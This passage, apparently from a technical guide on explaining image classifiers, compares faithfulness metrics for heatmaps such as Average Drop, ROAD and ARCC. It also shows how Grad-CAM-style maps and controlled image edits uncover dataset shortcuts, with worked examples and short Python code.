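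drop = max(0, Y − O) / Y

The result is the average over all pictures, and lower is better. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the drop is 67%.

Domeniconi and colleagues print O in the denominator instead of Y, which would make this drop 200%. The 2018 paper that introduced Grad-CAM++ and Average Drop divides by Y. The O is probably a mistake, because Domeniconi and colleagues later subtract the drop from 1, which makes sense only if the drop can't exceed 1. Anyone implementing the metric from their paper should divide by Y.

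### What to put in place of the removed parts

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the replacement matters. They used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Attention masking blocks the patch inside the transformer, so the model never processes it. Their "black" and "white" were 10 standard deviations below and above the average intensity, which is outside the range of the scans. Lower is better:

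| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. Grad-CAM's lead is 0.176 with attention masking. The black patches probably disturb the model so much that their position hardly matters.

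Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods changes with the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, because they are never more than 0.01 apart and their confidence intervals overlap. The shrinking gap to the random baseline is much more convincing. Their model was right only 57% of the time, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger classifiers.

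*Back to the Baseline* (2025) similarly argues that, in deletion and insertion tests in general, rankings of attribution methods are highly sensitive to the replacement. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average colour throughout and says this avoids unnatural pictures, but a grey square on a dog's face is also something the model never saw in training. Attention masking seems best for transformers. Convolutional networks can't skip part of a picture, so it's worth repeating the test with a second replacement, as it is when altering feature maps.

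### Comparing a map with a random order

An insertion score of 0.93 sounds excellent, but it means little without the score for a random order. Two 2026 papers with an overlapping group of authors show why. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, classified plant diseases, and Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, classified hand signs. Both used very similar small convolutional networks and tested the maps on 200 pictures:

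| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 | 41.5% |
| Plants, Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 | 61.6% |
| Plants, random order | 0.225 | 0.902 | – |
| Signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Signs, random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |

The plant maps have a higher insertion score than the sign maps, but they do only slightly better than a random order on that test and worse than random on the deletion test. The sign maps clearly beat a random order on both tests, so they are much better evidence that the network relies on the highlighted area.

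Mandal and colleagues say the deletion score is poor because a leaf fills most of the frame and shows disease all over, so the network can lose one compact area and still recognise the rest. That is plausible, but the random-order control may also contribute. It removes scattered pixels, which resembles adding noise, and in a separate test heavy noise cut the network's accuracy from 99.6% to 20%. Random deletion may therefore lower the score quickly by corrupting the whole leaf, even though it doesn't target important pixels.

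The insertion test has the opposite weakness. It starts from a blurred picture, and the network's accuracy stayed above 90% at all but the strongest of five levels of blur. If the network can already recognise the disease from a blurred leaf, restoring the pixels that a good map highlights can't improve the prediction much.

Removing a random half of the picture is the same as keeping the other half, so a random order should get about the same area on both tests if they use the same replacement. The areas were instead 0.225 and 0.902 for plants, and 0.211 and 0.605 for signs. Both papers mention only a blurred replacement, but the deletion test probably used a harsher one.

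Mandal and colleagues conclude that their maps score better than the control on both insertion and Average Drop. But their table has no Average Drop for the control, which they ran on only 50 of the 200 pictures. The only support left for their conclusion is an insertion lead of 0.03, reported without a margin of error.

A fairer control removes areas of the same size and smoothness as the map does. Shuffling the tiles, as in the listing above, matches only the size. Using the heatmap of a different image matches both, and shows how much of the score comes from images having their subject in the middle.

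### Trivial maps that fool the metrics

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the metrics themselves by scoring maps that contain no information. A map of all ones gets a perfect Average Drop, because multiplying by it leaves the picture unchanged. ADCC is supposed to prevent this by combining Average Drop (AD) with two other measures:

- Complexity (Cmx) is the average value of the map, so a map that highlights everything scores badly.
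- Coherency (Chn) is the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the masked picture.

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/Chn + 1/(1 − Cmx) + 1/(1 − AD) )

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so one very low value lowers the whole score. But a nearly constant map called HalfCAM can still score well. It is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. Masking with it only dims the picture, which most classifiers can handle. Suppose the drop is 10%. Complexity is 0.5, and Coherency is 1 if the map is always the same. ADCC is then 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73, close to the 0.75 that Byun and Lee quoted for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50.

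HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. HalfCAM scored low on ROAD, as did a map of random values and a map of ones with a single zero. When almost all pixels are tied, the order of removal is arbitrary, so removing the "most important" pixels has about the same effect as removing the "least important" ones.

Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replaced the Average Drop term with ROAD and called the result ARCC:

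ARCC = 3 / ( 1/Chn + 1/(1 − Cmx) + 1/ROAD )

With a Coherency of 0.9, a Complexity of 0.3 and a ROAD of 0.55, ARCC is 0.69. If ROAD falls to 0.05, ARCC falls to 0.13. The formula stops working when ROAD is negative. At a ROAD of −0.5, it gives 5.6, an impossibly high score for a map that ranks the pixels backwards. Code for ARCC therefore needs to treat negative ROAD values as zero.

ARCC includes two other terms besides ROAD because ROAD, like deletion and insertion, uses only the order of the map's values. Raising every value to the power ⅛ keeps the order but turns 0.01 into 0.56, so a faint background becomes a strong one. In one example, this left ROAD at 0.71 and lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63.

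The Complexity term helps catch maps that are too broad, but it rewards small values whether or not they're right, which also helps RefineCAM's multiplied maps. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* includes a more direct test of the values, Faithfulness Correlation, which removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the drop in the model's score correlates with each group's total attribution.

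### Pictures with a known answer

To find out which metric to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues made pictures for which they knew the right map. They drew circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and these six kinds of shape were the classes. Colour, size, angle and position were random, and all classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the kind of shape could predict the label. The test pictures used new backgrounds.

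One study trained four networks, made maps with ten attribution methods, and used cosine similarity to measure how well each map matched the outline of the shape in the image. A good metric should give higher scores to maps that match the outline better. Of the metrics tested, ARCC's scores correlated best with the cosine similarity, and Average Drop's correlated worst.

They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts. Its score averages three things: whether the map covers the parts the model needs, whether a part's importance matches the change when that part is removed, and whether the map picks out the right parts when the target class changes. ARCC and ROAD were about equally good here, and Average Drop was again the worst.

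The networks classified about 99% of the shape dataset correctly, so Domeniconi and colleagues assume that the correct map is the whole shape. The accuracy shows that the networks use the shape, since nothing else predicts the class, but not that they use all of it. One corner might be enough to recognise a triangle. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to use the background inside the circle, which the outline may leave out.

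Cosine similarity with the full shape can give a precise map and a sloppy one the same score. If a network uses only a quarter of the shape and the map marks exactly that quarter, the similarity is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for a map that covers the whole shape plus an area of background three times the shape's size.

Using the outlines as the reference may also favour ARCC, because many of the shapes are small and a metric that rewards compact maps will tend to agree with the outlines. The tie on FunnyBirds, which scores parts by the effect of removing them, fits this explanation. The case against Average Drop is stronger, because it came last on both datasets and also gave HalfCAM a misleadingly good score. ROAD alone seems a reasonable default, with Complexity reported separately.

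### Why overlap with annotations isn't faithfulness

Localisation scores compare a map with a hand-drawn annotation of the image. The pointing game checks whether the map's peak falls inside the object's bounding box, and energy scores measure the share of the map's total value that falls inside the box. These scores are popular because they need no extra passes through the model, but for the same reason they can't show which parts of the image the model used.

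Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model could learn to detect the cross instead of the tumour. A faithful map would then highlight the cross and get a localisation score of zero, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the tumour would get a perfect score. People who rate heatmaps by eye can also favour the unfaithful map.

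Good localisation also doesn't settle whether a map reflects the model. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their deletion scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. A map can even overlap the target region better while reflecting the model less exactly, as in Draelos and Carin's comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM.

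Localisation is the right measure when the aim is to find the object, for example to draw boxes without box labels. It is also useful when something else guarantees where the evidence is, as in the two-object pictures from *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both uses need a control, such as the random map of Nishankar and colleagues, whose peak fell inside the box more than half the time.

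### When tests or methods disagree

Insertion and deletion can disagree without either being wrong. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, separate two properties of a set of regions S:

sufficiency = the score when only S remains

necessity = 1 − the score when S is missing

In the earlier example, either of the dog's two ears is enough for the full score. If that score is 0.90, the left ear alone has a sufficiency of 0.90 but a necessity of only 0.10. A map that highlights one ear will do well on insertion and badly on deletion. Hiding both ears together checks for this kind of redundancy.

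Some methods have an unfair advantage on one test. Gu and colleagues search directly for the regions with the highest sufficiency, so their search is designed to produce a high insertion score. Score-CAM has a similar advantage on tests that mask the picture with the map. *Learn to Rank* trains its method on a related objective, so it also reports ROAD and a comparison with object outlines to show that the gains aren't just due to the training. The best independent evidence for a method comes from a test it wasn't optimised for, preferably one that uses a different replacement for the removed pixels.

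Comparisons between methods also depend on whether the methods explain the same thing. Poolpol and colleagues made class-independent versions of the gradient methods by using absolute gradients and averaging the maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is behind attention rollout at 0.413 and not far from the random baseline at 0.512. Ranking Grad-CAM above rollout therefore partly reflects the advantage of being given the class to explain.

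If two methods disagree about a picture, you can test the tiles that only one of them ranks highly. Taking the ten highest tiles from each map and dropping the ones they share leaves two groups of equal size. You can then hide each group separately and compare how far the logit falls. If hiding the first map's tiles lowers the logit by 2.1 and hiding the second's lowers it by 0.3, the first map is the better guide to this picture. If neither has much effect, you can hide both groups together in case each makes up for the loss of the other.

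Disagreement over a whole dataset is harder to settle, and with enough metrics almost any method can come first on one of them. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* scores fifteen methods on nine metrics and reports faithfulness, localisation and class sensitivity separately, which is better than averaging them into one ranking. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes at least one randomisation check, one faithfulness measure, one stability measure and the method's known failure modes. Choosing the metrics before computing any maps makes the result more convincing. If two methods swap places when the replacement changes from grey to blur, the comparison is best reported as a tie.

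## Finding shortcuts and dataset bias

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. Test accuracy often doesn't reveal shortcuts, because the test images usually come from the same source and contain the same cue. Heatmaps have helped people find several shortcuts. In the best-documented cases, the heatmap only raised a suspicion, which someone then tested by changing the images or the training data.

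### A doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%.

The network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

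Selvaraju and colleagues added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. In their examples, the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. Both networks correctly labelled one of the nurses, but the first network's map highlighted her face and the second's highlighted her sleeves.

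A rule that used only gender would get 85.5% of the original training pictures right, but only 50% of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, so the first network had probably learned other cues as well. The retraining supports the idea that the skewed data lowered accuracy, but it doesn't show that the face was the cue, since clothing can also differ between men and women. Editing the faces would have tested this directly. It is also unclear from the paper whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test set.

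### A source tag on horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One is a neural network, and the other uses Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from people.

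The neural network and the Fisher vector classifier were both good at recognising horses. Relevance propagation maps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag naming their source.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the pictures, which made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident in "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

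Together, these edits are convincing. The neural network's score stayed steady, so it's unlikely that cutting out the tag simply damaged the picture, and damage can't explain why a car was classified as a horse.

Neural networks can learn the same shortcut. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a network to separate the horse pictures from ImageNet photographs, and some of its heatmaps highlighted the tag. The network also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences.

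### Clustering the heatmaps

People first noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and use the links to divide them into clusters.
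4. Choose the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of the network of links.

If the heatmaps fall into four groups with no links between them, the first four eigenvalues are zero and the fifth is not. Real groups have some links, so the user looks for a large jump from one eigenvalue to the next.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four clusters of horse pictures: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The tag probably formed two clusters because resizing upright and wide pictures to the same shape puts it in different positions. A cue whose position varies between pictures would be harder to find this way.

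SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when looking through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network required square inputs, so preprocessing padded the edges of each image. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

Heatmaps can also rule out a suspected cue. The preprint of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an analysis of outputs in which the Fisher vector classifier and the neural network both seemed to depend on hurdles. The heatmaps suggested that only the Fisher vector classifier did, and that the neural network used the horses.

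This function clusters Grad-CAM maps that the batch loop has stored for one predicted class:

```python
from sklearn.cluster import SpectralClustering

def cluster(cams, n):                            # (N, 7, 7), on the CPU
    x = cams.relu().flatten(1)
    x = x / (x.sum(dim=1, keepdim=True) + 1e-8)  # compare shape, not strength
    groups = SpectralClustering(n, affinity="nearest_neighbors",
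                                random_state=0).fit_predict(x.numpy())
    groups = torch.from_numpy(groups)
    return groups, [cams[groups == g].mean(dim=0) for g in range(n)]
```

Clustering compares heatmaps position by position, so it works best when the pictures line up. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warps the heatmaps of brain scans to a standard brain before clustering them. For ordinary photographs, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each picture into meaningful regions and records how much of the heatmap falls in each. This can reveal a shortcut that appears in different places in different pictures, and the paper reports finding shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the pictures.

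Clustering is less reliable when the shortcut is complicated or almost every picture in a class contains it. Delzer and Bender (2026) found both problems in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, where they used SpRAy to label which pictures contained a misleading cue so that other methods could correct the model. If only a few horse pictures lack the tag, for example, they may be too few to form their own cluster.

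### Markers and borders in chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negatives came from a single US hospital system. Any consistent difference between the sources could therefore predict the label.

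The networks lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, which compares each X-ray with many reference images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, image edges and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7:

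| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders move to the top corners of a negative X-ray | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

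The last column follows from the p-values, which DeGrave and colleagues calculated as (r + 1) / (n + 1), where r of the n random patches had a larger effect. These figures describe individual X-rays, so they don't show how often a marker has such a large effect.

The evidence that the classifiers used the image borders is less direct. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network often changed the markers and the brightness of the borders, but it also changed the lungs, so real signs of disease were available to the classifiers too.

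Testing a classifier on another hospital's X-rays doesn't reveal every shortcut. Networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam well in both datasets, so a classifier that relied on these cues might still do well at a new hospital.

Some newer tools look for these problems before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks large X-ray collections and selects images for people to review. The software was motivated by shortcuts such as text annotations and patient positioning.

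### How to confirm a suspected cue

These cases suggest a procedure:

1. Compute heatmaps for the predicted class over a large batch, and store each one with the predicted and true labels.
2. Separate the correct predictions from the errors. A shortcut often produces correct predictions, but errors can show what happens when the cue and the label disagree, as with the male nurses.
3. Cluster the heatmaps in each group, and look at several pictures from every cluster.
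4. Write down a specific hypothesis, such as "a tag in the lower left corner raises the horse logit".
5. Count how often the cue occurs in each class of the training data.
6. Remove the cue from pictures that have it, add it to pictures that don't, and measure the change in the logit.
7. Make edits of the same size elsewhere in the pictures for comparison.
8. If the cue has a clear effect, correct the training data, retrain, and test on pictures where the cue no longer predicts the label.

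This function does steps 6 and 7 for a pair of prepared pictures, using the same kind of control as DeGrave and colleagues:

```python
def patch_test(a, b, top, left, h, w, k, n=1000):
    """Paste part of picture b into picture a and measure logit k."""
    def paste(i, j):
        x = a.clone()                            # (3, 224, 224)
        x[:, i:i+h, j:j+w] = b[:, i:i+h, j:j+w]
        return x

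    spots = [(top, left)]                        # the suspected cue
    for _ in range(n):                           # random places
        spots.append((torch.randint(225 - h, ()).item(),
                      torch.randint(225 - w, ()).item()))
    with torch.no_grad():
        base = model(a[None])[0, k]
        change = torch.cat([
            model(torch.stack([paste(*s) for s in spots[i:i+50]]))[:, k] - base
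            for i in range(0, len(spots), 50)])
    r = (change[1:] >= change[0]).sum().item()
    return change[0].item(), (r + 1) / (n + 1)
```

If `b` has the tag and `a` doesn't, a large positive change supports the hypothesis. Swapping the two pictures tests the effect of removing the tag. The change should then be negative, so the comparison in the second-to-last line has to be `<=`.

A few pairs aren't enough to show how much the model depends on the cue overall. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score to measure this. They take pictures that the model doesn't assign to the suspected class, add the cue, and calculate the share that the model now assigns to that class. If adding a tag changes the model's prediction to "horse" for 180 of 200 pictures, the score is 0.90. They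 treat a model as relying on the cue if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every class and cue tested.

An edit used to test for a shortcut has to remove the suspected cue completely. *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (2026) examined heatmaps for 20 video clips. The heatmaps highlighted the courtside crowd as well as the shooter in three-fifths of the three-point shots. The study then blurred regions that were repeatedly highlighted and measured the model's accuracy again, but it could not rule out a shortcut because the blur was only 7 pixels wide, which softens a crowd but leaves its colours and brightness largely unchanged. Replacing the crowd with one from another type of shot would be a stronger test.

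Cues that tend to occur together need to be edited separately. *ICON decomposition* (2026) trained a network on skin images with an artificial microscope lens as a shortcut for melanoma, then tested it on images where a timestamp often appeared with the lens. The timestamp was absent from the training images, but a method based only on correlations could easily attribute the network's score to it. Adding each cue separately would show which one changes the score.

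### Tests with planted shortcuts

In the historical cases, nobody knows how many other shortcuts the heatmaps missed. Adebayo and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts and tested whether heatmaps would reveal them. In each experiment, which used either X-rays of hands and knees or photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to one class in the training data. They also trained normal models for comparison.

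They tested four methods, none of them from the CAM family, and measured the similarity between heatmaps with SSIM. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the age of the bones:

| Comparison | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
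|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map and a map of just the tag, with the tag present | high | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map and a map of just the tag, with the tag present | low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models' maps, with the tag present | low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| The two models' maps, with the tag absent | low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

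The first row shows that heatmaps can reveal a visible cue in the picture. But the second row shows that they also highlighted the tag when the model wasn't using it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map was closer to the tag for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model by editing the picture, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model relies on the tag.

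Guided backpropagation has the highest score in all four rows, but a high score is bad in the last three. This fits its tendency to redraw strong edges whether or not the model uses them.

The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and only has pictures without it. Three of the four methods gave the two models quite different maps. But a user normally has only one model, so they can't make this comparison, and the map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when Adebayo and colleagues knew to look for it.

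They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). Only one of two groups learned about possible shortcuts beforehand. For classifiers with a shortcut, the median rating in both groups was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user must specify.

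A textbook exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a plain gradient map on a classifier trained to associate a white square in the corner with "automobile". It measures how often each heatmap peaks at that corner. With the square present, the rate was 100% for Grad-CAM and 96% for the gradient map. With the square absent, it was 92% for Grad-CAM and 56% for the gradient map.

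The book concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the cue isn't visible. That may be true for a cue that always appears in the same place, but someone who didn't know about the square would see only a highlighted empty corner and would still have to work out what used to be there.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps often contain information about unknown shortcuts, but people can't see it. They also criticised the SSIM comparisons. In a simple simulation, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 for matching the planted cue, but random noise scored 0.965, so SSIM values like those in the table are hard to interpret without a baseline.

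Their alternative was to train a second classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it used a shortcut. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 models with it and 100 without. The second classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30. Guessing would be right half the time. These are its accuracies for integrated gradients on two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes:

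| Planted cue | dSprites | dSprites, other classes, no cue present | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 80% | 59% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 72% | 61% | 98.7% |

The middle column is for pictures that neither contain the cue nor belong to the class it predicts. Even for these pictures, the heatmaps carried some information about the shortcut, although Cardozo and colleagues note that people can't see any obvious sign of it in them.

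This doesn't contradict the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, because the second classifier learned from 140 models that were known to have or not have the same shortcut. Someone checking a single model for an unknown shortcut doesn't have such a collection. The result does suggest that comparing a model's heatmaps with those of a reference model can reveal more than looking at them alone.

### Cues without a location

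*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) plants three kinds of shortcut: a small patch, a background and a colour cast. A heatmap can highlight a patch because it has its own location, but no region stands out for a colour cast, which covers the whole image.

A heatmap from ResNet-50's last layer can hide such a cue. Suppose a colour cast adds 3 to the class activation map at all 49 positions, and a dog adds 1 at five of them. Averaged over the 49 positions, the cast contributes 3.00 to the logit and the dog 0.10. Min-max scaling then sets the dog's positions to 1 and all others to 0, so the heatmap highlights only the dog, even though the cast makes up 97% of their combined contribution to the logit.

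A heatmap can't show which property of a highlighted area mattered to the model. If a model recognises a cat by the texture of its fur and ignores its shape, the heatmap will still correctly highlight the cat.

| Suspected cue | What the heatmap may show | Edit that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, marker or watermark | a bright spot on the cue | cut it out, or paste it into another class |
| Padding or border | bright edges | change the padding or crop the edges |
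| Background | bright areas outside the object | swap the background |
| Texture of the object | the object | change the texture but keep the outline |
| Blur or sharpness | the object, or no clear pattern | blur or sharpen pictures from every class |
| Colour cast, brightness or contrast | the object, or no clear pattern | match these properties across classes |

Edits to the whole image also damage real evidence for the class, so their effects need to be compared across classes. If blurring lowers every class's logit by about the same amount, that is weak evidence of a shortcut. But suppose most of the sharp training images were labeled "beagle". If blurring makes the classifier mistake beagles for other breeds but has little effect on its predictions for other breeds, the classifier probably uses sharpness as a cue for "beagle".

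Another option is to test whether the cue can predict the label by itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trains networks to detect particular cues, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether those networks can separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays. The networks could do this in COVIDx, a public dataset built by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

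This shows that a shortcut is available, but doesn't show that a given model uses it. Similarly, a feature map may encode a shortcut that the model doesn't use. *ICON decomposition* found that the early layers of both its shortcut model and its normal model encoded the microscope lens because the lens was in the test images.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses heatmaps to look for cues that people can't see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. Its method, OSCAR, compares three models: the one under test, one trained on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. OSCAR divides each heatmap into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over the test set.

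For example, suppose the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces. These are made-up ranks, where 1 is the most important:

| Region | Model under test | Balanced model | Sex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Jaw | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation with the sex model is 0.8 for the model under test but only 0.2 for the balanced model. This suggests that the model under test uses cues to a person's sex, and the jaw is the region to investigate first.

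Achara and colleagues tried OSCAR on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. They report that the correlations reflected how strongly sex and the label were associated in the training data, and that the method could distinguish localised shortcuts from diffuse ones. Reducing the influence of the suspected regions at test time also narrowed the accuracy gap between groups. But OSCAR requires the user to name the suspected attribute, label the pictures with it and train two more models. Two models can also rank the same regions highly while using different features within them, so a high correlation still needs to be checked with a test that changes the picture.

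## What a heatmap cannot show about a decision

Even if the hook is on the right layer, the score is the right logit and the heatmap does well on a perturbation test, the heatmap contains only totals. At layer4 of ResNet-50, each of its 49 values combines contributions from 2,048 channels, so it doesn't show what each channel contributed. The captured feature maps still contain some of what the totals leave out, but finding the rest requires running the model again on altered images.

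### The same region for two different reasons

Imagine two classifiers that share every layer up to layer4 but have different final layers. To keep the example small, only two channels matter for "beagle": one responds to drooping ears and the other to a brown and white coat. Each model's class activation map is a weighted sum of the two:

| Position | Ear channel | Coat channel | Model A: 0.7 × ears + 0.1 × coat | Model B: 0.1 × ears + 0.7 × coat |
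|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Neck | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two heatmaps are identical. But if someone edits the photograph to make the dog black and the coat channel falls to zero, the value at the head drops to 2.8 for model A and 0.4 for model B. Model B would probably miss beagles with unusual colouring, and you couldn't tell this from its heatmap.

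At this layer, it's easy to undo the sum. This code uses `cam`, `maps` and `k` from the earlier listings to find the channels that contribute most at the brightest position:

```python
row, col = divmod(cam.argmax().item(), 7)
shares = model.fc.weight[k].detach() * maps[0, :, row, col] / 49
values, channels = shares.topk(5)        # largest additions to the logit
print(channels.tolist(), values.tolist())
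```

For model A the ear channel would come first, and for model B the coat channel. Real channels don't come with labels, though.

### Splitting a heatmap into named concepts

Concept-based methods group the channels into patterns that a person might recognise. Deep Feature Factorization does this, but someone then has to work out what each pattern means. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, start from the names instead. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), leaves the classifier unchanged and works like this:

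1. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat.
2. For each training picture, the method draws a small red circle at each grid position in turn. CLIP scores how well each circled picture matches each phrase, which gives one rough map per phrase.
3. Holding these maps fixed, the method finds the pattern of channels for each phrase that best reconstructs the classifier's activations.
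4. For a new picture, it holds the patterns fixed and finds how much of each one is present at every position.

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with three methods whose concepts have no names. One of these, FACE, also trains its concepts to reproduce the classifier's output. The insertion score measures how well the top concepts restore the prediction, and the deletion score measures how much the prediction suffers without them. Higher is better for both. These are the results for a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes:

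| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

LAD also had the best deletion score on photographs of the retina, 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn its own maps on ImageNet instead of using CLIP's, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507.

These scores show that the patterns matter to the classifier, but they don't test whether the names are right. A pattern for the outline of a cat's head could easily be named "pointy ears", because the two occur in the same place. The vocabulary also limits which names are available. A language model asked to describe horses is unlikely to suggest a source tag in the lower left corner, even if the classifier relies on one.

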